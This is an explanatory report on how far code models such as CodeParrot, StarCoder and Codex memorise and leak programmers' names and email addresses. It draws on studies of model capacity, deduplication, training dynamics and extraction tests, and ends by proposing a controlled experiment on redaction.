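Junk text in the training data made rare facts much harder to store. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that had 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that had 1,000. Most code is unrelated to its authors' contact details, so it may also make rare names harder to store, although it teaches the model things that junk does not.

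Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's domain name at the top of a page. A repository name at the top of a code file, or the standard opening of a copyright line, might have a similar effect, though their experiments didn't include code.

### What deduplication changes

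Deduplication can greatly reduce the number of times a name appears. If 5,000 repositories contain copies of the same library, with its author's name at the top, removing the duplicates leaves one copy. Deduplication barely reduces the count for someone whose name appears in 3,000 different files, because the files differ even if their first lines are identical.

Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with every repeated passage removed, then gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages and checked whether they could produce the rest. Models with very small training sets reproduced every passage. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it almost matched the rate for passages the models had never trained on, so almost all of the remaining successes were good guesses.

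This result is reassuring for a person who appears once in a very large, well-deduplicated corpus. But it describes the average passage, and an address that recurs in many otherwise different files appears in training much more often than the average passage does.

### When the name appears during training

Zucchet and colleagues followed a model with 44 million parameters, not counting its token tables, as it trained on biographies like the ones Allen-Zhu and Li used. They tested it on each person with wordings it hadn't seen for that person in training, so it couldn't succeed by recalling sentences.

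The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. If there are 200 equally common birthplaces, a model with only this information needs log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits to predict one. Performance then stayed at that level for a long time while the model developed the internal connections needed to use the preceding name when predicting a fact about a person. The model learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

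According to Zucchet and colleagues, the final model doesn't retain data it processed before the end of the plateau. If Vosk's only appearance came that early, it would probably leave no usable trace. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, following the rule

p(i) ∝ 1 / i^α

where i is a person's rank by frequency. The best value of α for shortening the plateau was between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the person ranked 1,000th. Code is also uneven in this way, with a few maintainers named in far more files than everyone else. The drawback for the model is that it learns the rarest people more slowly.

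Once the models began to learn about individuals, they also began to give confident but wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. A model might therefore answer a question about Vosk with a plausible address that belongs to someone else or to nobody.

A model can also lose facts it has learned. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts at intervals during training. The model's recall of a fact improved after each exposure and then decayed. A model should therefore retain names that recur throughout training better than names that appear only near the beginning.

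But later data doesn't always weaken a model's memory of earlier data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that similar-looking personal information later in training could cause a model to reproduce details it had processed earlier. This accounted for up to a third of memorisation in their tests. Adding some people's details increased memorisation of other people's by up to 7.5 times, and removing some details could lead the model to memorise others. One programmer's decision to leave a dataset could therefore change the risk for the people who remain.

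### Is there room for everyone?

Researchers estimate a model's capacity by giving it more information than it can store and measuring how much it retains. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented facts and got 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues used random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement over chance must come from memorisation. They drew each token from 2,048 possibilities, which makes the information in a 64-token sequence

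64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits

Their models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits for models that memorised random labels. The table applies each estimate to a model with 15.5 billion parameters, the size of StarCoderBase.

| Test | Bits per parameter | Capacity |
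|---|---|---|
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78–0.83 | 12–13 gigabits |
| Facts with 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 15.5 gigabits |
| Facts with 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 31 gigabits |
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 56 gigabits |

Suppose that a name and its email address take 100 bits to store. A hundred million pairs would then need

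100,000,000 × 100 = 10 gigabits

That is less than any of the estimates, and far more pairs than a code corpus is likely to contain. The 43 million name-and-address combinations that Rossi and Zacchiroli counted in Software Heritage would take 4.3 gigabits.

These totals are rough. They assume that the capacity figure Morris and colleagues measured in models of up to 20 million parameters also holds for a model 775 times as large. A code model also has to use its weights for code. Even 56 gigabits is only 7 gigabytes, while StarCoder's training data came to 816 gigabytes, so the model can't store most of it. If capacity for rare personal facts fell to a twentieth, as it did in the junk experiment, the 15.5 gigabits in the second row would shrink to about 0.8, enough for 8 million pairs.

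A model therefore has room to store many programmers' addresses, but it won't necessarily learn them. The biographies in the first experiment contained about 57 bits of information per person, or 5.7 million bits for all 100,000 people. At 2 bits per parameter, the model had room for more than 40 times as much, yet it couldn't answer the questions when trained on fixed biographies.

### Which details do code models learn?

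The invented biographies contain only a few kinds of fact, all in ordinary English. In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) examined real personal information in code. They collected 9,000 Java files from version 2 of The Stack, 1,500 for each of six types of information, and used 7,200 of them for training.

The researchers fine-tuned six released code models rather than training any from scratch. They ran ten passes with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The two CodeLlama models came from Llama 2, a general language model, and the three Qwen2.5-Coder models had also trained on ordinary prose. It is unclear which model was the sixth, because the paper names it Stable Code-3B in the text but starcoder2-3b in the tables. Some of the models may already have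 trained on the public files used in the experiment.

After each pass, the researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct item. They averaged these probabilities to get a measure of confidence:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10

An item gets a high average probability only if its probability is high from an early pass. IP addresses were the easiest type to learn on this measure, with fewer than 1 per cent below 0.1. At least 66 per cent of keys stayed below 0.1, and the models also did poorly on about half of the usernames and passwords. Names and email addresses were in between, and many of their probabilities varied considerably between passes.

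Yang and colleagues then tested what the models would leak by removing each item from its file, along with 50 neighbouring tokens, and asking the model to fill the gap. The table totals their results for the five models whose identity is clear.

| Type | Sixth model, leaks in 1,200 attempts | Other five models, leaks in 6,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | 170 (14.2%) | 216 (3.6%) |
| Username | 155 (12.9%) | 382 (6.4%) |
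| Password | 90 (7.5%) | 145 (2.4%) |
| Key | 74 (6.2%) | 95 (1.6%) |
| Name | 56 (4.7%) | 331 (5.5%) |
| Email address | 42 (3.5%) | 318 (5.3%) |

In five of the six models tested, both names and usernames leaked more often than IP addresses. One possible reason is that a username often appears several times in a file, so a model could sometimes copy it from the remaining text without having memorised it. The paper's summary emphasises that IP addresses are easy to learn and likely to leak, but this depends heavily on the sixth model.

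Among items of the same type, those that were easier for the models to learn generally leaked more often. Yang and colleagues estimated that keys that were hard to learn leaked 10 to 45 percentage points less often than easy ones, after allowing for features of the code such as its length and complexity. For names, the difference was at most 4.5 points. These estimates need checking because the published columns for two pairs of different models are identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

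The smallest Qwen model leaked 58 names, the middle one 85 and the largest 131. CodeLlama's count fell slightly with size, from 31 to 26, so size wasn't the only influence. The experiment is closer to fine-tuning on a company's private code than to training StarCoder, because ten passes through a few thousand files give each name far more weight than it would have among hundreds of millions of files. Because every test had a model fill a gap in a file it had trained on, the results don't show whether it could answer a question about the person named there.

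### A one-time contributor and a maintainer

Suppose that Tobias Renn once corrects a spelling mistake in a popular library, and the project adds his name and address to its list of contributors. Jory Tannick has maintained the library for ten years, and his name and address appear in 3,000 different files. If training makes four passes through the corpus and nobody redacts it, their exposure looks like this:

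| | Renn | Tannick |
|---|---|---|
| Files after removing duplicates | 1 | 3,000 |
| Exposures in four passes | 4 | 12,000 |
| Settings | One list | Licence headers, author tags, package files and READMEs |

In the experiments with invented people, capacity had already halved at 100 exposures, and Renn has fewer than that. A model could still memorise his line, but that is fairly unlikely. Tannick has 12 times as many exposures as the models in those experiments needed to reach 2 bits per parameter, and his details come in several formats. A model would probably learn to complete his address and might also answer a question about it. If all 3,000 mentions were identical licence headers, a model would still probably complete the address, but it would be much less certain to answer questions about it.

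Redaction reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. StarPII missed about 2.6 per cent of the names in its test. At that rate, it would probably catch Renn's name but miss Tannick's in about 79 of his 3,000 files, which leaves 316 exposures over four passes. The real number could be close to zero or in the thousands, because a detector that catches or misses his name in one standard header will probably do the same in the next.

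## What have models trained only on code or papers been shown to know about people?

CodeParrot, a model trained only on Python files, reproduced hundreds of email addresses from its training data when researchers let it generate text without instructions. StarCoderBase, trained only on material from GitHub, did better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. Few other results show what a model can learn about people from technical data alone, because most well-known code models were first trained on ordinary text.

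### Which models learned from technical data alone?

A from-scratch domain model starts from random weights and is trained on data from only one technical field. A model can meet one condition without the other, and a developer can truthfully describe a model as "trained on code" even if it meets only one or neither.

CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce, meets only the first. As Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) explain in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Salesforce started with random weights but trained the models first on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that includes books and papers as well as some code. It then trained them on several programming languages (CodeGen-Multi), and trained some further on Python (CodeGen-Mono).

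Code Llama and Codex were not trained only on code or papers either. Code Llama came from the general model Llama 2, and OpenAI built Codex, which powered GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, from one of its general GPT models.

A model that starts from another model's weights can also count as trained only on technical data, if the earlier model was. BigCode made StarCoder by training StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python, so everything StarCoder learned came from GitHub.

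| Model | Starting point | Training data | Technical data alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeParrot | Random weights | Python files from GitHub | Yes |
| PolyCoder | Random weights | Code from GitHub | Yes |
| SantaCoder | Random weights | Python, Java and JavaScript from The Stack | Yes |
| StarCoderBase | Random weights | Code, issues, commits and notebooks from GitHub | Yes |
| StarCoder | StarCoderBase | More Python | Yes |
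| StarCoder2, 3 billion parameters | Random weights | Code, conversations and documentation, without Wikipedia | Nearly |
| StarCoder2, 7 and 15 billion | Random weights | Similar data, with Wikipedia and papers | No |
| Galactica | Random weights | Mostly papers, with reference works and some web text | No |
| CodeGen | Random weights | The Pile, then code | No |
| Codex | A GPT model | Code | No |
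| Code Llama | Llama 2 | Mostly code | No |

Researchers disagree about how CodeParrot was trained. Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe it as an existing GPT-2 model that its developers fine-tuned on programming problems. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, say that it was trained from scratch on Python files. The second account is more convincing because Yang and colleagues downloaded the training files and found long passages from them in the model's output. The confusion may have arisen because "GPT-2" refers to both a network design, which CodeParrot uses, and the general model that OpenAI trained with it.

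Even the models that count as trained only on code or papers have trained on ordinary language, which Li and colleagues put at about 20 per cent of StarCoderBase's tokens. A repository can contain almost anything, such as a novel uploaded to test a word counter. StarCoderBase still counts as a code-only model because collecting code from GitHub brings in such files.

### What CodeParrot wrote without a prompt

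Yang and colleagues (not the team that fine-tuned six code models in 2025) generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens each from CodeParrot, prompting it with only the special token that marks the start of a document. They then searched the training data for exact copies of at least six lines from these outputs. About 57 per cent of the outputs contained copied text, and they found 40,125 different copied passages.

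They also scanned the outputs for three types of sensitive information. After leaving out local IP addresses and any email address containing the word "example", they found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that were also in the training data.

That is about one email address for every 22 outputs. Together, the outputs had at most

20,000 × 512 ≈ 10.2 million tokens

so CodeParrot wrote at least 89 email addresses per million tokens, against the roughly 3 per million (probably an underestimate) that Elazar and colleagues found in The Stack. The Stack covers many languages besides Python, but much of the difference may come from where the model starts writing. At the top of a file, programmers usually put licence headers, and CodeParrot does the same. When Yang and colleagues sorted 381 of the copied passages by hand, 216 contained licence or copyright text.

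Someone using the model normally would also get some of this text. In another test, the researchers gave CodeParrot the first line of a function, as a programmer might. It completed the function and then often went on to write licence text and import statements, as if it had started a new file. The researchers categorised 381 copied passages from this test, and 222 of them contained licence or copyright text.

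The 914 addresses are only part of what CodeParrot memorised. The first 5,000 outputs contained 14,645 different copied passages, and the last 5,000 still added about 7,500 new ones, so more outputs would probably have revealed more addresses.

The experiment shows that a model can memorise contact details from code alone, but it provides less evidence about what the model learned about the people concerned. Yang and colleagues didn't count names, check how many of the addresses belonged to individuals rather than companies and mailing lists, or ask CodeParrot whose address it had written.

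The training data probably made memorisation more likely. CodeParrot's developers removed exact copies of files but not repeated licence headers, and the cleaning steps that Yang and colleagues describe don't include redaction.

The same researchers did a smaller test on StarCoder, whose training data BigCode had redacted. They ranked its outputs by how likely they were to contain memorised text, and found code from 75 of the top 100 outputs on GitHub. They chose a ranking method that favours program logic over licence text, and didn't report how many names or addresses the outputs contained. The result confirms that StarCoder memorises code but doesn't show how well redaction protected people.

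### Can from-scratch models finish a passage they trained on?

Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested whether models could continue part of a file word for word. They randomly selected 150-token passages from Python files that had at least five copies on GitHub, gave the first 100 tokens of each passage to a CodeGen-Mono model, and kept 1,000 passages that it completed correctly. The final test was harder because each model received only the middle 50 tokens and had to produce the last 50.

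| Model | Learned from general text first? | Passages completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, 16 billion parameters | Yes | 47.1% |
| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion | No | 31.4% |
| CodeGen-Mono, 2.8 billion | Yes | 30.3% |
| CodeParrot-small, 0.1 billion | No | 8.8% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | A general model | 5.8% |

CodeParrot did slightly better than the CodeGen model the researchers used to choose the passages, although CodeGen was nearly twice its size. A model evidently doesn't need training on general text to memorise code.

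While sorting the passages, the researchers found several examples of memorised names, email addresses and usernames. But they had used CodeGen to choose the passages, so these examples show what CodeGen had memorised and don't show whether CodeParrot reproduced any of them. CodeParrot did complete eight of the 13 passages that were mainly licence text, where a programmer's name is most likely to appear. Thirteen passages are too few for a reliable rate.

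StarCoderBase wasn't in the comparison because it was too large for the researchers' hardware. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) later tested its successor, StarCoder2, in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*. They took 1,000 passages from Java files in version 2 of The Stack, each with more than three copies in the training data. Given 100 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 50 exactly in 38.9 per cent of cases. Given 250 tokens, it did so in 48.3 per cent. The rates for the 15-billion-parameter model were 45.5 per cent with 100 tokens and 54.9 per cent with 250.

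Two of the researchers sorted the passages by type and agreed on 899 of them. The table shows how many were completed from 100 tokens by the 3-billion-parameter model trained without Wikipedia.

| Type of passage | Passages | Completed exactly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists, dictionaries and other stored data | 164 | 124 | 76% |
| Licences | 124 | 85 | 69% |
| Program logic | 388 | 115 | 30% |
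| Documentation | 173 | 32 | 18% |
| Tests | 50 | 3 | 6% |

The model most often memorised stored data and licences, which are also likely to contain personal details. Salerno and colleagues report "numerous examples of names, emails, and GitHub links" among the memorised text but give no count.

The names and addresses may have got through StarCoder2's redaction, but some or all of them may instead have come from 20,000 other Java files that Salerno and colleagues used to fine-tune the models. The researchers tested whether the models had memorised these files too, and found the names and addresses while sorting passages from both sets of files. They filtered the fine-tuning files for length and automatically generated content, but don't mention redacting them.

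The high success rates should also be interpreted with care, because the researchers chose passages with several copies. In the fine-tuning experiment, success rates were only 4.9 to 7.5 per cent for passages that occurred once.

A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised the file it came from. Before any fine-tuning, the StarCoder2 models could already complete 25 to 30 per cent of the most repeated passages in the fine-tuning files. The models weren't supposed to have seen these files in training, because Salerno and colleagues took them from a collection that excludes near-copies of files in The Stack. Java is repetitive, and the same licence wording appears in many projects. A model could therefore complete a standard warranty notice without having trained on that particular file, though this explanation is much weaker for an email address.

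### What do the Codex and Copilot findings show?

People often cite Copilot as proof that code models leak personal information. Yang and colleagues mention a report that it had produced real people's names and physical addresses. *Not trained on MS closed source* (excors, 2022), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes a GitHub FAQ which said that Copilot's training data included personal data from public code. According to the quoted passage, GitHub found in its tests that Copilot rarely repeated such data verbatim, and it had added a filter for email addresses in standard formats, though users could still get around the filter with enough effort.

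These reports show that a coding assistant can reveal personal information, but not that it learned the information from code, since Codex started from a general model. Copilot might also have copied a name or address from the programmer's open files, which it uses as context.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues used CodeGen to measure how much a model retains from earlier training after it is trained on code. They tested it on 1,000 passages of ordinary text from the Pile that another model, GPT-Neo, had memorised. The table shows how many of these passages two sizes of CodeGen could complete after each stage of training.

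| Stage | 2.8 billion parameters | 16 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| After the Pile | 57.5% | 77.9% |
| After several programming languages | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| After more Python | 20.2% | 22.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which were not trained on the Pile, completed between 0.1 and 1.8 per cent of these passages, so CodeGen's remaining 20 per cent or so must be mostly memory of the Pile. The passages were not specifically about people, but there is no obvious reason why personal details would be forgotten first.

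Some models retain less. GPT-Code-Clippy, a small code model built from GPT-Neo, couldn't complete any of the passages, while the GPT-Neo model of the same size completed 17.2 per cent. Salerno and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on Java, the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model could complete only eight of the 124 licence passages, down from 85.

Codex is closer to another case that Salerno and colleagues cite, in which a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 leaked personal information from its original training data. To prove that Codex learned a particular address from code, someone would have to find the address in its code data and show that it wasn't in its text data. Outsiders can't do this because OpenAI hasn't published enough about the training data.

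### StarCoderBase's general knowledge

Extraction tests measure what a model can copy from its training data. Li and colleagues also gave StarCoderBase several tests of language and general knowledge, and compared it with CodeGen-Multi, GPT-NeoX (a general model from EleutherAI) and two sizes of LLaMA.

| Test | Chance level | StarCoderBase (15.5 billion) | CodeGen-Multi (16 billion) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | LLaMA (7 billion) | LLaMA (13 billion) |
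|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers | 25% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 32.9% | 35.1% | 46.9% |
| CoQA, F1 score | – | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score | 50% | 55.5% | 61.3% | – | – | 63.4% |
| Toxic responses, by classifier | – | 0.42% | 0.21% | – | – | 0.74% |
| Responses with offensive words | – | 1.12% | 0.82% | – | – | 1.43% |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects in the sciences, social sciences and humanities. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the share it knows is

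k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

This gives about 12 per cent for StarCoderBase, 13 per cent for the smaller LLaMA model and 29 per cent for the larger one. StarCoderBase did about as well as some general models, but none did very well.

Li and colleagues published only the average across all subjects, which doesn't show how well StarCoderBase answered questions about people, in psychology for example, as opposed to computer science. It probably did better than chance in some non-technical subjects. If a third of the questions were technical and the model guessed on all the others, it would have needed about 53 per cent on the technical ones to average 34.2, which seems too high for a model of this quality.

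StarCoderBase may also have trained on the test questions. Li and colleagues removed files containing material from five programming and maths tests, but their list doesn't include MMLU or the other tests in the table. If someone had uploaded MMLU questions and answers to a repository, the model could have memorised them.

In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers a series of connected questions about it. The F1 score measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones, with no fixed chance level. Because the passage contains the information the model needs, a good score shows that StarCoderBase could follow ordinary English, including references back to earlier questions, but not that it had stored any facts about people.

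Another test, bAbI, consists of short stories, many of them about characters moving around and picking things up. StarCoderBase scored 50.4 per cent, slightly above GPT-NeoX at 46.8. OpenAI's much larger code-davinci-002 reached 68.6.

### Stereotypes and offensive language

StereoSet comes closer to measuring what a model has learned about people. Each item is a sentence with a gap and three possible words to fill it, one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. An invented example is "The accountant was ___ at the party", with the options "quiet", "loud" and "triangular".

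The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model prefers the stereotypical word to its opposite, so a model with no preference scores 50. StarCoderBase scored 55.5 overall, with its lowest score for professions (53.2) and its highest for gender (58.8). On gender, LLaMA scored 66.5 and CodeGen 67.3.

A poor language model could also score near 50 because it can't tell the words apart. StereoSet checks for this with a language score, the share of items for which the model prefers a meaningful word to the meaningless one. A combined score uses both:

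combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the stereotype score. StarCoderBase's language score was 86.2, almost the same as LLaMA's 87.6 and CodeGen's 87.3. Its combined score was

86.18 × 44.47 / 50 = 76.65

against 64.14 for LLaMA and 67.55 for CodeGen.

StarCoderBase had therefore learned which words make sense in sentences about people, and it seems to have picked up some stereotypes from GitHub. A score of 50 per cent would mean no preference for stereotypes, and StarCoderBase scored about half as far above that level as CodeGen did. The two models are similar in size, but CodeGen had trained on the Pile, which includes general text that may have taught it more stereotypes. The models also differ in their code data and amount of training, so the comparison can't show which difference was the cause.

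However, CodeGen did worse than StarCoderBase on both MMLU and CoQA, even though it had trained on general text. A developer can't assume that a code model knows less about the world just because it never trained on books or news.

To test for toxic language, Li and colleagues gave the models 10,000 sentence openings that often lead language models to write something offensive. A classifier marked about 42 of StarCoderBase's responses as toxic, and about 112 contained a word from a list of potentially offensive terms, though the list also catches harmless uses. Still, leaving out general web text doesn't seem to have kept the model from learning to write offensively.

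Li and colleagues also got StarCoderBase to act as a technical assistant with only a prompt, without training it to follow instructions. The model had to continue a conversation in which one person asks for help and another gives it. GitHub issues contain many such conversations, although the prompt may have supplied much of the pattern. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with selected examples and didn't measure how well the model understood what users wanted.

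### Galactica and invented papers

There is less evidence about models trained on papers. The best-known example is Galactica, Meta's science model, although its training data also included reference works and some web text. Its developers marked the citations in its training papers so that it would learn to predict which work an author would cite next. Larger versions predicted citations more accurately.

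To predict citations, a model has to learn something about which researchers have worked on which subjects. It can learn that a person is connected with a subject without learning what that person wrote. Meta released a public demo of Galactica in November 2022 and withdrew it within days, after users reported that it made up papers and credited them to real researchers.

Suppose a user asks for work on sensor drift, and the model cites a nonexistent paper by Harbin, the invented researcher whom Vosk cites. The model learned correctly that Harbin studies drift, but used that connection to make a false claim about him. Removing email addresses from the training papers wouldn't prevent the false citation, because the connection comes from his name in other people's citations.

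The reports from the demonstration were individual examples, so they don't show how often Galactica made such mistakes. Galactica was also trained on material other than papers, so the reports can't show what it would have learned from papers alone.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained matching models from scratch on redacted and unredacted versions of the same technical data and then asked them about people. CodeParrot and StarCoderBase are the closest existing pair, since BigCode redacted StarCoderBase's training data and CodeParrot's developers apparently did not redact theirs. But StarCoderBase also has ten times as many parameters and was trained on 86 programming languages instead of one, so if it revealed fewer addresses, redaction might not be the reason.

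A proper comparison would train two models with the same network, files and training order, one on the original text and the other on text with personal information redacted. To avoid exposing real programmers, researchers could add invented ones to the files, some appearing once and others thousands of times. They would repeat the training with different random starting weights, because two models can differ by chance even when trained on the same data.

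The researchers could then ask each model to complete a programmer's copyright line and to answer a direct question about the same person. They would also need to ask about people who are not in the data, to measure how often the models guess.

Redaction leaves most information about people's behaviour in place, so testing what models know about behaviour would need a different design. Researchers could show the models the start of a disagreement between two programmers and test whether they can predict who will give way or explain why someone is apologising. Training a third model on the same code without comments, READMEs or conversations would show how much of this ability comes from people's own words rather than from their programs.

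A model of about a billion parameters, similar to SantaCoder, would be a better choice for the experiment than StarCoderBase, which is larger than necessary, or CodeParrot-small, which has only 110 million parameters. CodeParrot-small memorised far less than the full CodeParrot, so a negative result from a model that size would be hard to interpret.
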